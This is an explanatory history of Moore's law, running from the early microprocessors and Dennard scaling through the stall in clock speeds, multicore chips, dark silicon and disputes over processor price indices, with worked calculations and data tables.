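The historian Cyrus Mody describes two explanations for the pace of Moore's law in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*. The writer Kevin Kelly believes that the pace is inherent in the materials of microelectronics. If so, companies could do little to change it. Another historian, David Brock, compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, since the leading firms in effect agreed to maintain it. Under such an agreement, the pace could end when the firms stopped paying for it.

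The early record suggests that Moore's law described a trend the industry was not deliberately following. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology coined that name only in the mid-1970s. Moore told Mollick that he did not think anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast or even paid attention to it. Yet the density gain from finer lines stayed on almost exactly the same exponential trend for 35 years, most of them before the industry had a shared plan.

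Competition, as well as the materials, can produce a regular pace without a plan. Mollick gives the example of memory chips with 64K (about 64,000) bits, around 1980. American firms used new and difficult techniques in these chips to prepare for the next generation at the same time, and ran late. Japanese firms improved their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. A delay at a few American companies could once have postponed the whole generation, but now a late company lost its customers, and by 1983 Japanese firms had three quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Rushing ahead with risky techniques had also cost firms sales, so they had reason to keep to the expected schedule.

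The case that Moore's law served as a target is stronger from the 1990s. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, with machines and materials from different suppliers. A new lens is of little use without a matching photoresist, and both take years to develop, so companies needed a common date to aim for. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published roadmaps that listed the line widths and other requirements for each future generation, and an international roadmap followed. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes this as a deliberate strategy. It argues that because Intel relied on other companies for its equipment and materials, Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps to control the direction and pace of innovation.

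The roadmap called for a new manufacturing process every three years, each with twice the density of the last. According to Moore, once companies recognised this rhythm, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors. That would raise the growth in density from 26 to 41 percent a year, a change that is difficult to explain by materials alone. Moore was not a neutral judge of his own law's influence, but if he is right, firms treated the roadmap's pace more as a minimum to beat than as an agreed speed.

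Mody takes a middle position, arguing that materials limit how quickly engineers can learn to shrink circuits, but that within those limits, companies keep up the pace because each believes its suppliers and rivals will. According to the trade magazine Bits&Chips, Moore came to agree with Mead that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

By 1995 the industry's capital costs were rising much faster than its revenue, and Moore had come to think that finance would determine the rate of progress. When Intel set up its first factory in 1968, a typical machine cost about $12,000. In 1995 Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years, a thousand times as much, although it processed only about 16 times the area of silicon per hour.

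## The microprocessor and the rule for shrinking transistors, 1971 to 1979

By 1970 factories could put about 2,000 transistors on a chip, but chips that complex were hard to sell. A thousand transistors wired to run one calculator's printer were useless in anything else, unlike a single logic gate, which fits into almost any digital product. The calculator's manufacturer had to pay for the design and the masks and could spread that cost only over its own sales. Stanley Mazor, who helped specify Intel's first microprocessor, estimates in *The History of the Microcomputer* (1995) that a custom chip made commercial sense only if the product sold around 100,000 units. Calculators were the only commercial products that sold in such numbers, while computer manufacturers together made a few thousand machines a year.

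Memory chips avoided the problem because every computer needs memory. A programmable processor gives logic chips the same advantage. It carries out instructions read from memory, so the same chip can do a different job when given new instructions. If ten companies each sell 10,000 units of a different product, none sells enough to justify its own chip, but one processor that suits all ten reaches Mazor's threshold.

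### A calculator order

In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom asked Intel to design a set of chips, each specialised for a task such as reading the keyboard or driving the printer. Mazor remembers eight chips, while the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *4-bit microprocessor (Intel, U.S.A.)* gives 13. Either number was too many for Intel, a new memory-chip company with two designers for the job.

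Ted Hoff of Intel proposed building the calculator around a small general-purpose computer instead. This design needed four kinds of chip: a processor (the 4004), a read-only memory (ROM) for the program, a memory for the numbers in use, and a simple chip that provided extra connections. The program contained everything specific to one calculator, so Intel could adapt the ROM to a new customer by changing one mask and keep the other chips the same.

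An ordinary computer's processor needed about ten times as many transistors as would fit on a chip, so Hoff and Mazor designed a simpler one. The 4004 handled four bits at a time, enough for one decimal digit, while a typical small computer handled 16. Gwennap (1996), a history of microprocessors, calculates that this removed three quarters of the transistors in the arithmetic circuits and in the registers, which hold the numbers being worked on. The chip had no instructions for multiplying or dividing. Its registers stored each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The chip had to keep refreshing the charge, but cells that did not need refreshing would have taken up twice the area. Intel also made its transistor gates from silicon instead of metal. A similar chip from Texas Instruments, which still used metal gates, took up about twice the area.

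These economies made the 4004 slow, but a calculator only has to keep up with someone pressing keys. Each keystroke set off thousands of instructions. Adding one digit of a long number took 80 microseconds, about as long as on the IBM 1620, a computer that had sold for $100,000 in 1960.

When Busicom's engineer Masatoshi Shima arrived to check the plans, he found that Intel had done no work on them for five months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame Intel 4004 Microprocessor*. Federico Faggin, whom Intel had just hired, designed the four chips with Shima's help, leaving the 4004 until last because it was the most complex. Intel shipped the first 4004s to Busicom in February 1971. After obtaining the right to sell the chips to other customers, it advertised them that November. The processor cost less than $100 when bought in quantity. Its other uses included taxi meters, petrol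 pumps, traffic lights and lifts.

### Was the 4004 the first?

The main rival claims come from Texas Instruments. Datapoint, a maker of computer terminals, had designed an 8-bit processor out of many small chips, and both Intel and Texas Instruments tried to put it on one chip. According to Gwennap, Texas Instruments' 1971 patent on this work is the first recognised patent claim on a microprocessor. Intel's patent on the 4004 family does not claim the single-chip processor as an invention. Texas Instruments never got its chip into production. Intel began selling its version, the 8008, in April 1972, but Datapoint never used it.

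Texas Instruments also made the TMS 1000, which put program and data memory on the same chip as the processor. It was closer to a complete computer than the 4004, which needed at least a separate ROM chip. Gwennap dates the TMS 1000 to late 1972, a year after the 4004 went on sale. Jon Peddie Research's *Happy birthday 4004 and thank you* places the two in the same period and says that probably no one will ever know which company was first. The 4004 has the best claim if "first" means the first single-chip processor that any customer could buy.

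### From 2,300 transistors to 68,000

Intel's 8080 of 1974 had many more instructions than the 8008 and a 40-pin package, up from the 4004's 16 pins. It ran the Altair, a kit that Gwennap calls the first personal computer. The 8086 of 1978 handled 16 bits at a time. The 8088, a version with a narrower connection to memory, followed in 1979, and IBM chose it for its personal computer. Motorola's 68000, also from 1979, had 32-bit registers but did its arithmetic 16 bits at a time.

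| Chip | Year | Transistors | Feature size | Chip area | Clock speed | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 10 µm | 12 mm² | 0.75 MHz | 190 |
| Intel 8080 | 1974 | 4,500 to 6,000 | 6 µm | 20 mm² | 2 MHz | 220 to 300 |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 3 µm | 33 mm² | 5 MHz | 890 |
| Intel 8088 | 1979 | 29,000 | 3 µm | – | 5 MHz | – |
| Motorola 68000 | 1979 | 68,000 | – | 44 mm² | – | 1,550 |

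The dates, transistor counts and feature sizes of the Intel chips come mainly from Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*. The areas of the 4004 and the 68000 come from the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor* and *M68000 microprocessor*, and the 8080's comes from WikiChip's *8080*. Intel's guide lists 6,000 transistors for the 8080, but a 2012 Intel poster lists 4,500, as does Mazor. Both Intel sources list the 4004's clock speed as 108 kHz, but Gwennap gives 750 kHz and Halfhill's *The Intel 4004's 35th Anniversary* (2006) gives 740 kHz. The 4004 needed eight clock cycles for its shortest instructions, so at 750 kHz it carried out at most 94,000 a second. Intel's figure of 108 kHz is closer to that instruction rate than to the clock speeds Gwennap and Halfhill give.

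Ken Shirriff, who studies old chips under a microscope, traced every transistor on an 8086 and found 19,618, fewer than Intel counted. Shirriff (2023), in *Counting the transistors in the 8086 processor*, explains that Intel counted every place where a transistor could be. A ROM is a grid of such places, and in the 8086 a transistor stands for a one and a gap for a zero. Adding the gaps brings Shirriff's total to 29,277. Intel had some reason to count them, since a gap takes up as much room as a transistor and the total does not change when engineers revise the ROM's contents.

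All this affects the growth rate. From the 4004 to the 68000, the count grew 29.6-fold in eight years, so the doubling time is

*T* = 8 × 0.693 / ln(29.6) = 1.6 years

If the trend ends at the 8086 instead, the count grew 12.6-fold in seven years, and the doubling time is 1.9 years.

| Last chip in the trend | Growth since the 4004 | Doubling time | Growth in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
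| 68000, 1979 | 29.6-fold | 1.6 years | 69-fold |
| 8086, 1978 | 12.6-fold | 1.9 years | 37-fold |
| 8088, 1979 | 12.6-fold | 2.2 years | 24-fold |
| 8086, 1978, real transistors only | 8.5-fold | 2.3 years | 21-fold |

Microprocessors beat the two-year doubling that Moore announced in 1975 if the period ends with the 68000, but they fell short if it ends with the 8088, which came out in the same year. The choice matters because the period contains only four or five doublings. Halving the 68000's transistor count would lengthen the doubling time from 1.6 to 2.1 years, whereas halving the count of Nvidia's Rubin changed the 47-year average by only a tenth of a year. An average over a few recent years of AI chips is as easy to shift as the one for the 1970s.

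### How much of the growth was density?

The 68000 had almost 30 times as many transistors as the 4004, but it was 3.7 times the size, so its density was only about 8 times as high. Density doubled every 2.7 years between the two chips. If the comparison ends at the 8086 instead, density rose 4.6-fold and doubled every 3.2 years. Larger chips, which depended on better yield, account for nearly two of the 4.9 doublings in transistor count between the 4004 and the 68000.

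Density also rose by less than the feature sizes suggest. Going from 10 micrometres to 3 should fit about 11 times as many transistors, or (10/3)², into the same area, but the 8086 had only 4.6 times as many per unit area as the 4004. One reason is that the wiring shrank less than the transistors. On an early 8086, Shirriff's *Die shrink* (2020) measured transistor channels 3 micrometres long, but 11 micrometres from one metal line to the next. If the metal lines and gaps on the 4004 were each 10 micrometres wide, that distance had been 20 micrometres, and shrinking it to 11 would raise density only 3.3 times, or (20/11)². The actual gain falls between 3.3 and 11, as expected if both transistors and wiring take up room.

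The metal pads around the edge of a chip also limit how much it can shrink. Shirriff compared an early 8086 with one from about 1986, in which Intel had reduced the length and width of the internal circuits to 64 percent of the original. The circuits shrank to about 40 percent of their former area, but the whole chip shrank only to 54 percent, because the pads had to stay large enough for connecting wires.

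Memory chips grew faster when measured in bits. Intel introduced a 1,024-bit chip in 1970. The Computer History Museum's *MOS DRAMs Replace Magnetic Core Arrays* dates the first 4K chip to 1973 and the first 16K chip to 1976. Capacity grew 16-fold in six years, a doubling every 18 months. However, the 1970 chip used three transistors to store each bit, while later chips used one transistor and a capacitor, so the number of transistors in the storage cells grew only from about 3,000 to 16,000, a doubling every 2.5 years. The rest of the gain came from the simpler cell, an example of what Moore called cleverness.

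Transistors could also be packed more densely in memory chips. Mazor reports that the memory-like chips of 1965 were two to five times as dense as chips with irregular logic, because they needed so little internal wiring. A trend line that starts with a processor and ends with a memory chip would therefore overstate progress.

### Why a transistor cannot simply be printed smaller

Making a good small transistor takes more than finer lithography. The source and drain of a MOSFET are surrounded by depletion regions, which contain almost no mobile charge and widen as the voltage rises. In a long channel, these regions occupy only the ends. If engineers shorten the channel and change nothing else, the regions reach far under the gate, and the drain begins to influence the channel along with the gate. The transistor then turns on at a lower gate voltage than intended.

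A group at IBM worked out how to avoid this in 1970. IBM wanted a memory chip to replace the fast magnetic drums and disks that sat between a computer's main memory and its ordinary disks. The target was a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousand times less than main memory cost. Dale Critchlow, who ran the department, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that this required dimensions of about one micrometre, a fifth of those in use. Robert Dennard managed the small group that did the work. They decided to scale down a transistor they understood, keeping the electric fields inside it the same, rather than design a new one from scratch. Within days Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen had derived the rules.

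The idea had forerunners. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report on scaling by Thomas Stanley of RCA, and Critchlow says that engineers of the time, who worked with slide rules, were used to scaling designs up and down. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) became the standard account, and engineers now call its rule Dennard scaling.

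### Deriving Dennard scaling

Choose a factor *k* greater than 1. Divide every length in the transistor by *k*, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the oxide under the gate. Divide every voltage by *k*. Multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by *k*. The rest follows step by step:

1. **Depletion regions.** Their width is proportional to the square root of the voltage divided by the impurity concentration. The voltage falls by *k* and the concentration rises by *k*, so the width falls by √(*k*²), which is *k*. The regions take up the same share of the channel as before.
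2. **Electric field.** A field is a voltage divided by a distance. Both fall by *k*, so the field is unchanged, and electrons move at the same speed over a shorter distance.
3. **Area.** Length and width both fall by *k*, so the area falls by *k*².
4. **Current.** It is proportional to the channel's width divided by its length, times the square of the voltage, divided by the oxide thickness. The ratio of width to length does not change. The voltage term falls by *k*², and the thinner oxide raises the current by *k*, so the current falls by *k*.
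5. **Capacitance.** The charge a gate holds per volt is proportional to its area divided by the oxide thickness. It falls by *k*²/*k*, or *k*.
6. **Delay.** To switch the next transistor, the current *I* has to deliver a charge equal to the capacitance *C* times the voltage *V*, which takes a time *CV*/*I*. The numerator falls by *k*² and the denominator by *k*, so the delay falls by *k*.
7. **Power.** Power is voltage times current, and each falls by *k*, so the power per transistor falls by *k*².
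8. **Power per area.** Power and area both fall by *k*², so their ratio does not change.

With *k* = 2, a chip of the same size holds four times as many transistors, each switching twice as fast, and gives off no more heat. The energy per switching operation, power times delay, falls by a factor of *k*³, or eight. The same change improves density, speed and energy use, so the manufacturer does not have to trade one against another.

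Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with *k* = 5. They made a large transistor with a channel about 5 micrometres long and an oxide layer 100 nanometres thick, and a small one with a channel about 1 micrometre long and an oxide layer 20 nanometres thick, then measured the current in each at different voltages. When they adjusted the small transistor's voltage and current scales by a factor of five, its curves nearly matched the large one's. They considered the exact match in current partly luck, since they did not know the channel lengths precisely. More accurate measurements showed that electrons moved about 10 percent less freely in the small transistor because it contained more impurities. When Dennard presented the work at a conference in 1972, people in the audience laughed at the 20-nanometre oxide because many thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical limit.

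The 1974 paper also identified two problems with wires that the rule does not solve. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-section. Shrinking divides the length by *k* but the cross-section by *k*², so the resistance rises by a factor of *k*. A signal's travel time along the wire depends on resistance times capacitance, and that product stays the same while the transistors get *k* times faster. Delays in long wires therefore offset part of the gain in speed. The current per square micrometre of the wire's cross-section also rises by a factor of *k*, which can make the wires less reliable. Dennard and colleagues suggested widening the wires that supply power, and Intel did so around the edge of the 8086 when it shrank the chip.

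Leakage is the other exception. Below a transistor's threshold, the voltage at which it turns on, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on size. Suppose the current falls tenfold for each 0.1 volt below the threshold. If the threshold is 2 volts, lowering the gate voltage from there to zero reduces the current tenfold 20 times. Dividing the threshold by five, as in the experiment, leaves 0.4 volts and only four tenfold reductions, so far more current leaks when the transistor is off. In 1974 this was mainly a problem for memory chips, which lose their stored charge through leakage, but it later helped end Dennard scaling.

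### From 10 micrometres to 3

For the step from the 4004 to the 8086, *k* is 10/3, or about 3.3. The table compares Dennard scaling with what Critchlow calls constant-voltage scaling, in which engineers shrink the dimensions but keep the voltage the same. With constant voltage, the current in step 4 rises by a factor of *k*, which changes the results of the later steps.

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | From 10 to 3 µm | Constant voltage | From 10 to 3 µm |
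|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 1/*k*² | 0.09 | 1/*k*² | 0.09 |
| Delay | 1/*k* | 0.3 | 1/*k*² | 0.09 |
| Power per transistor | 1/*k*² | 0.09 | *k* | 3.3 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1 | *k*³ | 37 |
| Energy per switching operation | 1/*k*³ | 0.03 | 1/*k* | 0.3 |

At the same voltage, the transistors would in theory be even faster, but each square millimetre would give off 37 times as much heat. Mazor notes that, without special cooling, a small chip package could shed only about half a watt, so the industry could not have kept the 4004's voltage.

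The 4004 ran on about 14 volts. The rule divides that by 3.3, which gives 4.2 volts at 3 micrometres, and Intel's 3-micrometre process used 5 volts, according to WikiChip. Intel therefore ended fairly close to the rule, but its voltages did not fall evenly. At 6 micrometres the rule would have allowed 8.4 volts, while the 8080 needed supplies of +12, +5 and −5 volts, according to *Recollections of Early Chip Development at Intel*.

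Speed also increased about as much as predicted, after correcting for a change in transistor type. The 4004 used p-channel transistors, in which holes (gaps where electrons are missing) carry the current, while the 8086 used n-channel transistors, in which electrons do. Electrons move more easily than holes, and Mazor puts the gain from this switch at about a factor of two. Multiplying that by the 3.3 from scaling gives 6.7, which is also the ratio of the two clock speeds. Such close agreement must be partly chance, because clock speed also depends on how many gates a signal passes through in each cycle.

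### Staying at 5 volts

The larger departure from Dennard scaling began once chips reached 5 volts. Most of the other chips on a circuit board belonged to a bipolar family called TTL (transistor–transistor logic), which ran on 5 volts, and customers wanted microprocessors and memories that could share that supply. Critchlow reports that manufacturers then kept shrinking their transistors for at least 15 years without lowering the voltage.

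Shirriff reproduces data on Intel's manufacturing processes that show the effect. Intel made the first 8086 with a process it called HMOS, then introduced HMOS II in 1979 and HMOS III in 1982. A logic gate switching as fast as it can uses power equal to the energy per switching operation divided by the delay.

| | HMOS | HMOS II | HMOS III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel length | 3 µm | 2 µm | 1.5 µm |
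| Oxide thickness | 70 nm | 40 nm | 25 nm |
| Gate delay | 1 ns | 0.4 ns | 0.2 ns |
| Energy per switching operation | 1 pJ | 0.5 pJ | 0.25 pJ |
| Power per gate (calculated) | 1 mW | 1.25 mW | 1.25 mW |
| Area of the same circuit, relative to HMOS | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Power per area, relative to HMOS (calculated) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Under Dennard scaling, HMOS II would have run on 4 volts and its power per area would have stayed the same. It ran on 5 volts instead, and power per area doubled in one generation. The higher voltage helped make the gates 2.5 times as fast, although the circuits had shrunk by only 20 percent in length and width. It also strengthened the electric field across the oxide. At 5 volts, this field was almost three times as strong in HMOS III as in HMOS, and Critchlow says that such fields raised concerns about reliability.

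The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip. The 5-volt period suggests that Dennard scaling was necessary over decades, but not in every generation. Transistor counts kept rising even as heat per area rose, partly because early chips gave off so little heat and partly because manufacturers switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws almost no current except when switching. By the late 1980s these advantages were running out, and manufacturers of the fastest processors began moving to 3.3 volts.

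## Rising clock speeds and their end, 1980 to 2012

A fast microprocessor ran at 25 megahertz in 1985 and at 3 gigahertz in 2002, according to the MIT researcher Thompson (2020). Clock speed grew by almost a third a year over that period. At that pace it would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018, but Thompson's example for that year ran at only 4 gigahertz, with six cores (complete processors on the same chip). Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stopped rising. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that Intel reduced its feature size by 30 percent every 1.9 years on average from 1994 to 2014.

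### The price of computing up to 2006

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) compared the speeds of 253 computing devices and methods, starting with a person doing sums by hand, whose speed was set to 1. Nordhaus rated early calculators by how fast they could add and recent computers by benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs. Linking different tests over such a long period could have introduced large errors, so a colleague checked the index by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a modern personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this direct test, compared with 410 billion times in the linked index.

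The inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after 1980. These are logarithmic rates, in which a halving counts as 69 percent. In ordinary terms, the amount of computing a dollar bought grew by about 45 percent a year before 1980, doubling every 1.9 years, and by about 90 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 1.1 years. Progress was slowest between 1975 and 1985, as microprocessors were spreading, and fastest in the ten years after that. The data end in 2006, so they cover the boom in clock speeds but almost none of the period after it.

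Faster clocks account for only part of the gain in computing speed. In Nordhaus's sample, the median clock speed rose 224-fold, from 8 megahertz in the 1980s to 1.8 gigahertz in 2000–2006, while median computing speed rose about 5,600-fold. The remaining factor of 25 came from doing more work in each cycle, although this split is rough because the sample mixes machines of very different sizes.

### How designers added to the gains from shrinking

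The time a processor takes to run a program equals the number of instructions times the cycles per instruction times the length of a cycle. Smaller transistors shorten the cycle, and designers shortened it further by pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into stages, like an assembly line.

Suppose an instruction has to pass through 100 logic gates in a row, each taking 50 picoseconds. Without a pipeline, the cycle lasts 5 nanoseconds and the clock runs at 200 megahertz. With ten stages of ten gates each, the cycle lasts half a nanosecond and the clock runs at 2 gigahertz. Each instruction still takes 5 nanoseconds, but the processor finishes one every half nanosecond.

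A pipelined processor often reaches a branch, where the next instruction depends on a result it has not yet calculated. It predicts the next instruction and continues from there, and if the prediction is wrong, it discards the work. With 15 unresolved branches in progress, it needs to predict each one with 99.3 percent accuracy to have a 90 percent chance of getting them all right. Longer pipelines hold more unresolved branches, so they waste more work and energy.

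*CPU DB*, an article about a Stanford University database of 790 processors, reports that Intel's 80386 of 1985 had a two-stage pipeline and that Prescott, a 2004 version of the Pentium 4, had more than 30 stages. If clock speeds had risen only as fast as transistors improved, processors would have reached about 500 megahertz. Designers also used transistors for caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, and for circuits that work on several instructions at once. To separate the effects of faster transistors and better design, the Stanford group estimated how fast each old processor would be if it were made with newer transistors. The group found that the two had contributed almost equally to progress.

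### Rising heat

A chip's switching power is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its clock speed. Dennard scaling keeps power per area constant. The table compares the changes that Dennard scaling would give from the 80386 to the Pentium 4 with the approximate changes in *CPU DB*.

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Intel's processors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 1/16 | 1/16 |
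| Capacitance per area | 16 | 16 |
| Voltage | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Clock speed | 16 | 200 |
| Power per area (calculated) | 1 | 200 |

Two departures from the rule explain the factor of 200. Voltage was four times as high as the rule allows, which multiplies power by 16, and clocks were 12.5 times as fast. Measured power per area rose only about 32-fold, because engineers saved power by methods such as stopping the clock signal in idle parts of the chip. Those savings had levelled off by about 2005.

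Strict Dennard scaling from the 80386's 5 volts would have brought the Pentium 4 to 0.3 volts and avoided much of the heat, but leakage made a voltage that low impossible.

### The 60-millivolt limit

When a MOSFET is off, an energy barrier separates the electrons in the source from the drain. Heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross it anyway. The share that can cross a barrier of height *E* is proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. A gate voltage *V* can lower the barrier by at most *qV*, where *q* is the charge of an electron. Below the threshold, the current therefore changes at most as fast as

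*I* ∝ exp(*qV* / *kT*)

For the current to fall tenfold, the exponent has to fall by ln 10, which requires a change in gate voltage of

Δ*V* = (*kT*/*q*) × ln 10

At room temperature, 300 kelvin, *kT*/*q* is 25.9 millivolts. Multiplying by ln 10, or 2.303, gives a minimum of 59.5 millivolts, usually rounded to 60. As Dennard and colleagues had noted, this minimum depends on temperature but not on the transistor's size. At 85 °C it is 71 millivolts. Real transistors need more than the minimum because the gate does not control the barrier perfectly.

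Because the gate of a switched-off transistor is at zero volts, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts raises leakage by a factor of 10<sup>100/60</sup>, or about 46. A chip whose transistors leak 1 watt in total with a threshold of 0.4 volts would leak about 46 watts at 0.3 volts and more than 2,000 watts at 0.2 volts.

Engineers could not simply lower the supply voltage and leave the threshold voltage unchanged, because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. For example, if a transistor with a 1.2-volt supply and a 0.4-volt threshold shrinks by a factor of 1.4, Dennard scaling lowers the two voltages to 0.86 and 0.29, a difference of 0.57 volts. If the threshold stays at 0.4, the difference is only 0.46. Since current varies roughly with the square of this difference, the transistor delivers 36 percent less current than it would under Dennard scaling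 and is about 12 percent slower than before it shrank.

The oxide under the gate was also becoming too thin to shrink much further. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, a study of the limits of adding cores, concludes that Dennard scaling stopped at the 90 nm process node, which Intel used for Prescott.

If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 doubles the number of transistors that fit in an area but reduces the capacitance of each by only a factor of 1.4. Power per area therefore rises 1.4-fold at the same clock speed, and doubles if the clock speed also rises 1.4-fold. If chips already run as hot as their cooling allows, their manufacturer cannot raise the clock speed.

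Four gigahertz is therefore not a physical speed limit for transistors. IBM sold a 4.7-gigahertz processor, the POWER6, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) treats as a possible exception to the stall in clock speeds. The report attributes the stall to power use, which had become so high that further increases made little economic sense. Byrne and colleagues' data on Intel desktop processors fit this explanation. Among the models with benchmark scores, average maximum power rose from 70 watts in 2000–2004 to 94 in 2005–2009, then fell back to 70 in 2010–2013. Average clock speed rose only from 2.4 to 3.0 gigahertz over the three periods.

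### Tejas and the change to several cores

Intel had planned to follow Prescott with a processor code-named Tejas, with an even longer pipeline. In May 2004 it cancelled Tejas, along with a related server chip, and turned to processors with two cores. That October it also dropped plans for a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, leaving 3.8 gigahertz as the line's highest clock speed. Intel's first desktop processors with two cores went on sale in 2005.

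Several slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. If a core uses 100 watts, reducing both its voltage and its clock speed by 20 percent cuts its power to 0.8³ of the original, or 51 watts. Two such cores use 102 watts and do 1.6 times the work, if the work can be divided between them. This saving depends on being able to lower the voltage.

Extra transistors also bring diminishing returns within a single core. Under Pollack's rule, a core's performance grows with the square root of its complexity, and *CPU DB* found that the rule fit its data closely. Doubling the transistors in one core therefore makes it about 41 percent faster, whereas adding a second core can double the chip's output if the software is written to use both.

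### Amdahl's law

Few programs can be divided completely. If a fraction *p* of the running time can be spread over *n* cores and the rest cannot, the program speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds on one core, and 10 seconds of that work has to happen in sequence. On eight cores, the other 90 seconds shrink to 11.25, so the program takes 21.25 seconds and runs 4.7 times as fast. On 64 cores it takes 11.4 seconds and runs 8.8 times as fast, but for 10 of those seconds only one core is working, while the other 63 are idle and still leak current. No number of cores can make the program more than 10 times as fast, because the sequential 10 seconds remain.

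The effect of Amdahl's law varies enormously between programs. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* used a set of highly parallel test programs in which the fraction of the work that could be split among cores ranged from 0.75 to 0.9999. The law caps the speedup at 4 at the low end of that range and at 10,000 at the high end. Hennessy (2020) blames Amdahl's law for the end of the "easy" multicore era, but it matters much less for most of the arithmetic in AI.

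### Dark silicon

Even a perfectly divisible program cannot use every core if the chip cannot power them all. Engineers call the part of a chip that must stay unpowered at any moment "dark silicon". If voltage and clock speed stay the same, chips with the same power limit can run all their transistors in one generation, 71 percent in the next and about half in the one after that.

*Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* made a less drastic forecast, partly because it allowed for some further reduction in voltage. It combined transistor projections with data from 20 Intel and AMD processors to find the best arrangement of cores for each test program, with chip area and power fixed. By the 8 nm node, expected in 2018, as much as half of the chip might be dark. Performance would grow 7.9-fold between 2008 and 2018 on optimistic assumptions about transistors and 3.7-fold on conservative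 ones, compared with 32-fold if it doubled with each of the five generations.

According to the study, companies would be more likely to sell smaller chips than half-dark ones. Manufacturers can also run all the cores at a lower clock speed, or let one core run faster while the others are idle. *CPU DB* notes that processors often already reached their highest clock speeds only when the other cores were idle.

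### How much did single processors slow down?

*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), a chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook, tracks the best scores on SPEC, a widely used set of benchmarks. The doubling times below are calculated from its growth rates.

| Period | Performance, growth per year | Doubling time | Clock speed, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
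| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 2% |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | under 2% |

Performance kept growing for years after clock speeds stalled, but the later scores overstate how much the hardware improved. Since 2007, the highest scores have come from tests in which software automatically spreads parts of a program over several cores. Amdahl's law, which concerns several cores, can therefore help explain a slowdown in what the textbook calls single-processor performance. Better compilers, the programs that translate code into a processor's instructions, also raised scores. *CPU DB* describes one SPEC program whose score rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware.

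Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, adjusted the scores to remove the effect of automatically using several cores. Performance on floating-point programs grew by 64 percent a year before 2004 and by 21 percent a year afterwards. Growth on integer programs also slowed to 21 percent a year. Single-core performance growth therefore did slow after 2004, by about as much as the textbook estimates.

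### The dispute over prices

Even when performance grows more slowly, buyers may still get more computing per dollar if prices fall. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, report that performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10 percent a year after 2008. They cite the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose Producer Price Index tracks what manufacturers charge for microprocessors.

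The first figure appears to be a mislabelled price change. Byrne and colleagues report that the index fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004. If a price falls by 48 percent, a dollar buys 1/0.52 times as much, or 92 percent more. If the figure is indeed a price change, the official index shows an even sharper slowdown than Thompson and Spanuth describe.

Byrne and colleagues argue that the index itself was flawed because it follows the price of the same model from one period to the next. Suppose a manufacturer keeps selling a processor for $300 and introduces one that is 30 percent faster at the same price. Buyers can now get 30 percent more speed for their money, but the index records no change.

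The method had worked while Intel cut the list prices of older chips whenever better ones arrived. Intel cut the price of every desktop processor from 2000 and 2001 within a year of introducing it, but did so for about 60 percent of those from 2004 to 2009 and only about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have stopped cutting prices, or it may have given large customers unlisted discounts, and either would make the index misleading.

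Their alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates how the price of a product with fixed qualities changes. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted list prices to SPEC scores and estimated how much less a chip of the same performance cost in the second year. They preferred only prices from a chip's first year on sale, before any hidden discounts for age could build up.

| Price index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 | Extra performance per dollar, 2009–2013 |
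|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% a year | −26% | −6% | 6% a year |
| SPEC scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% | 72% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% | 37% |
| Technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% | 16% |

The last column follows from the price changes. The index based on technical features adjusts for quality using measures such as clock speed and the number of cores. It slows sharply after 2004. Byrne and colleagues reject it because clock speed no longer reflected the performance users got. Their objection is reasonable, but it relies on SPEC scores, which software had partly inflated.

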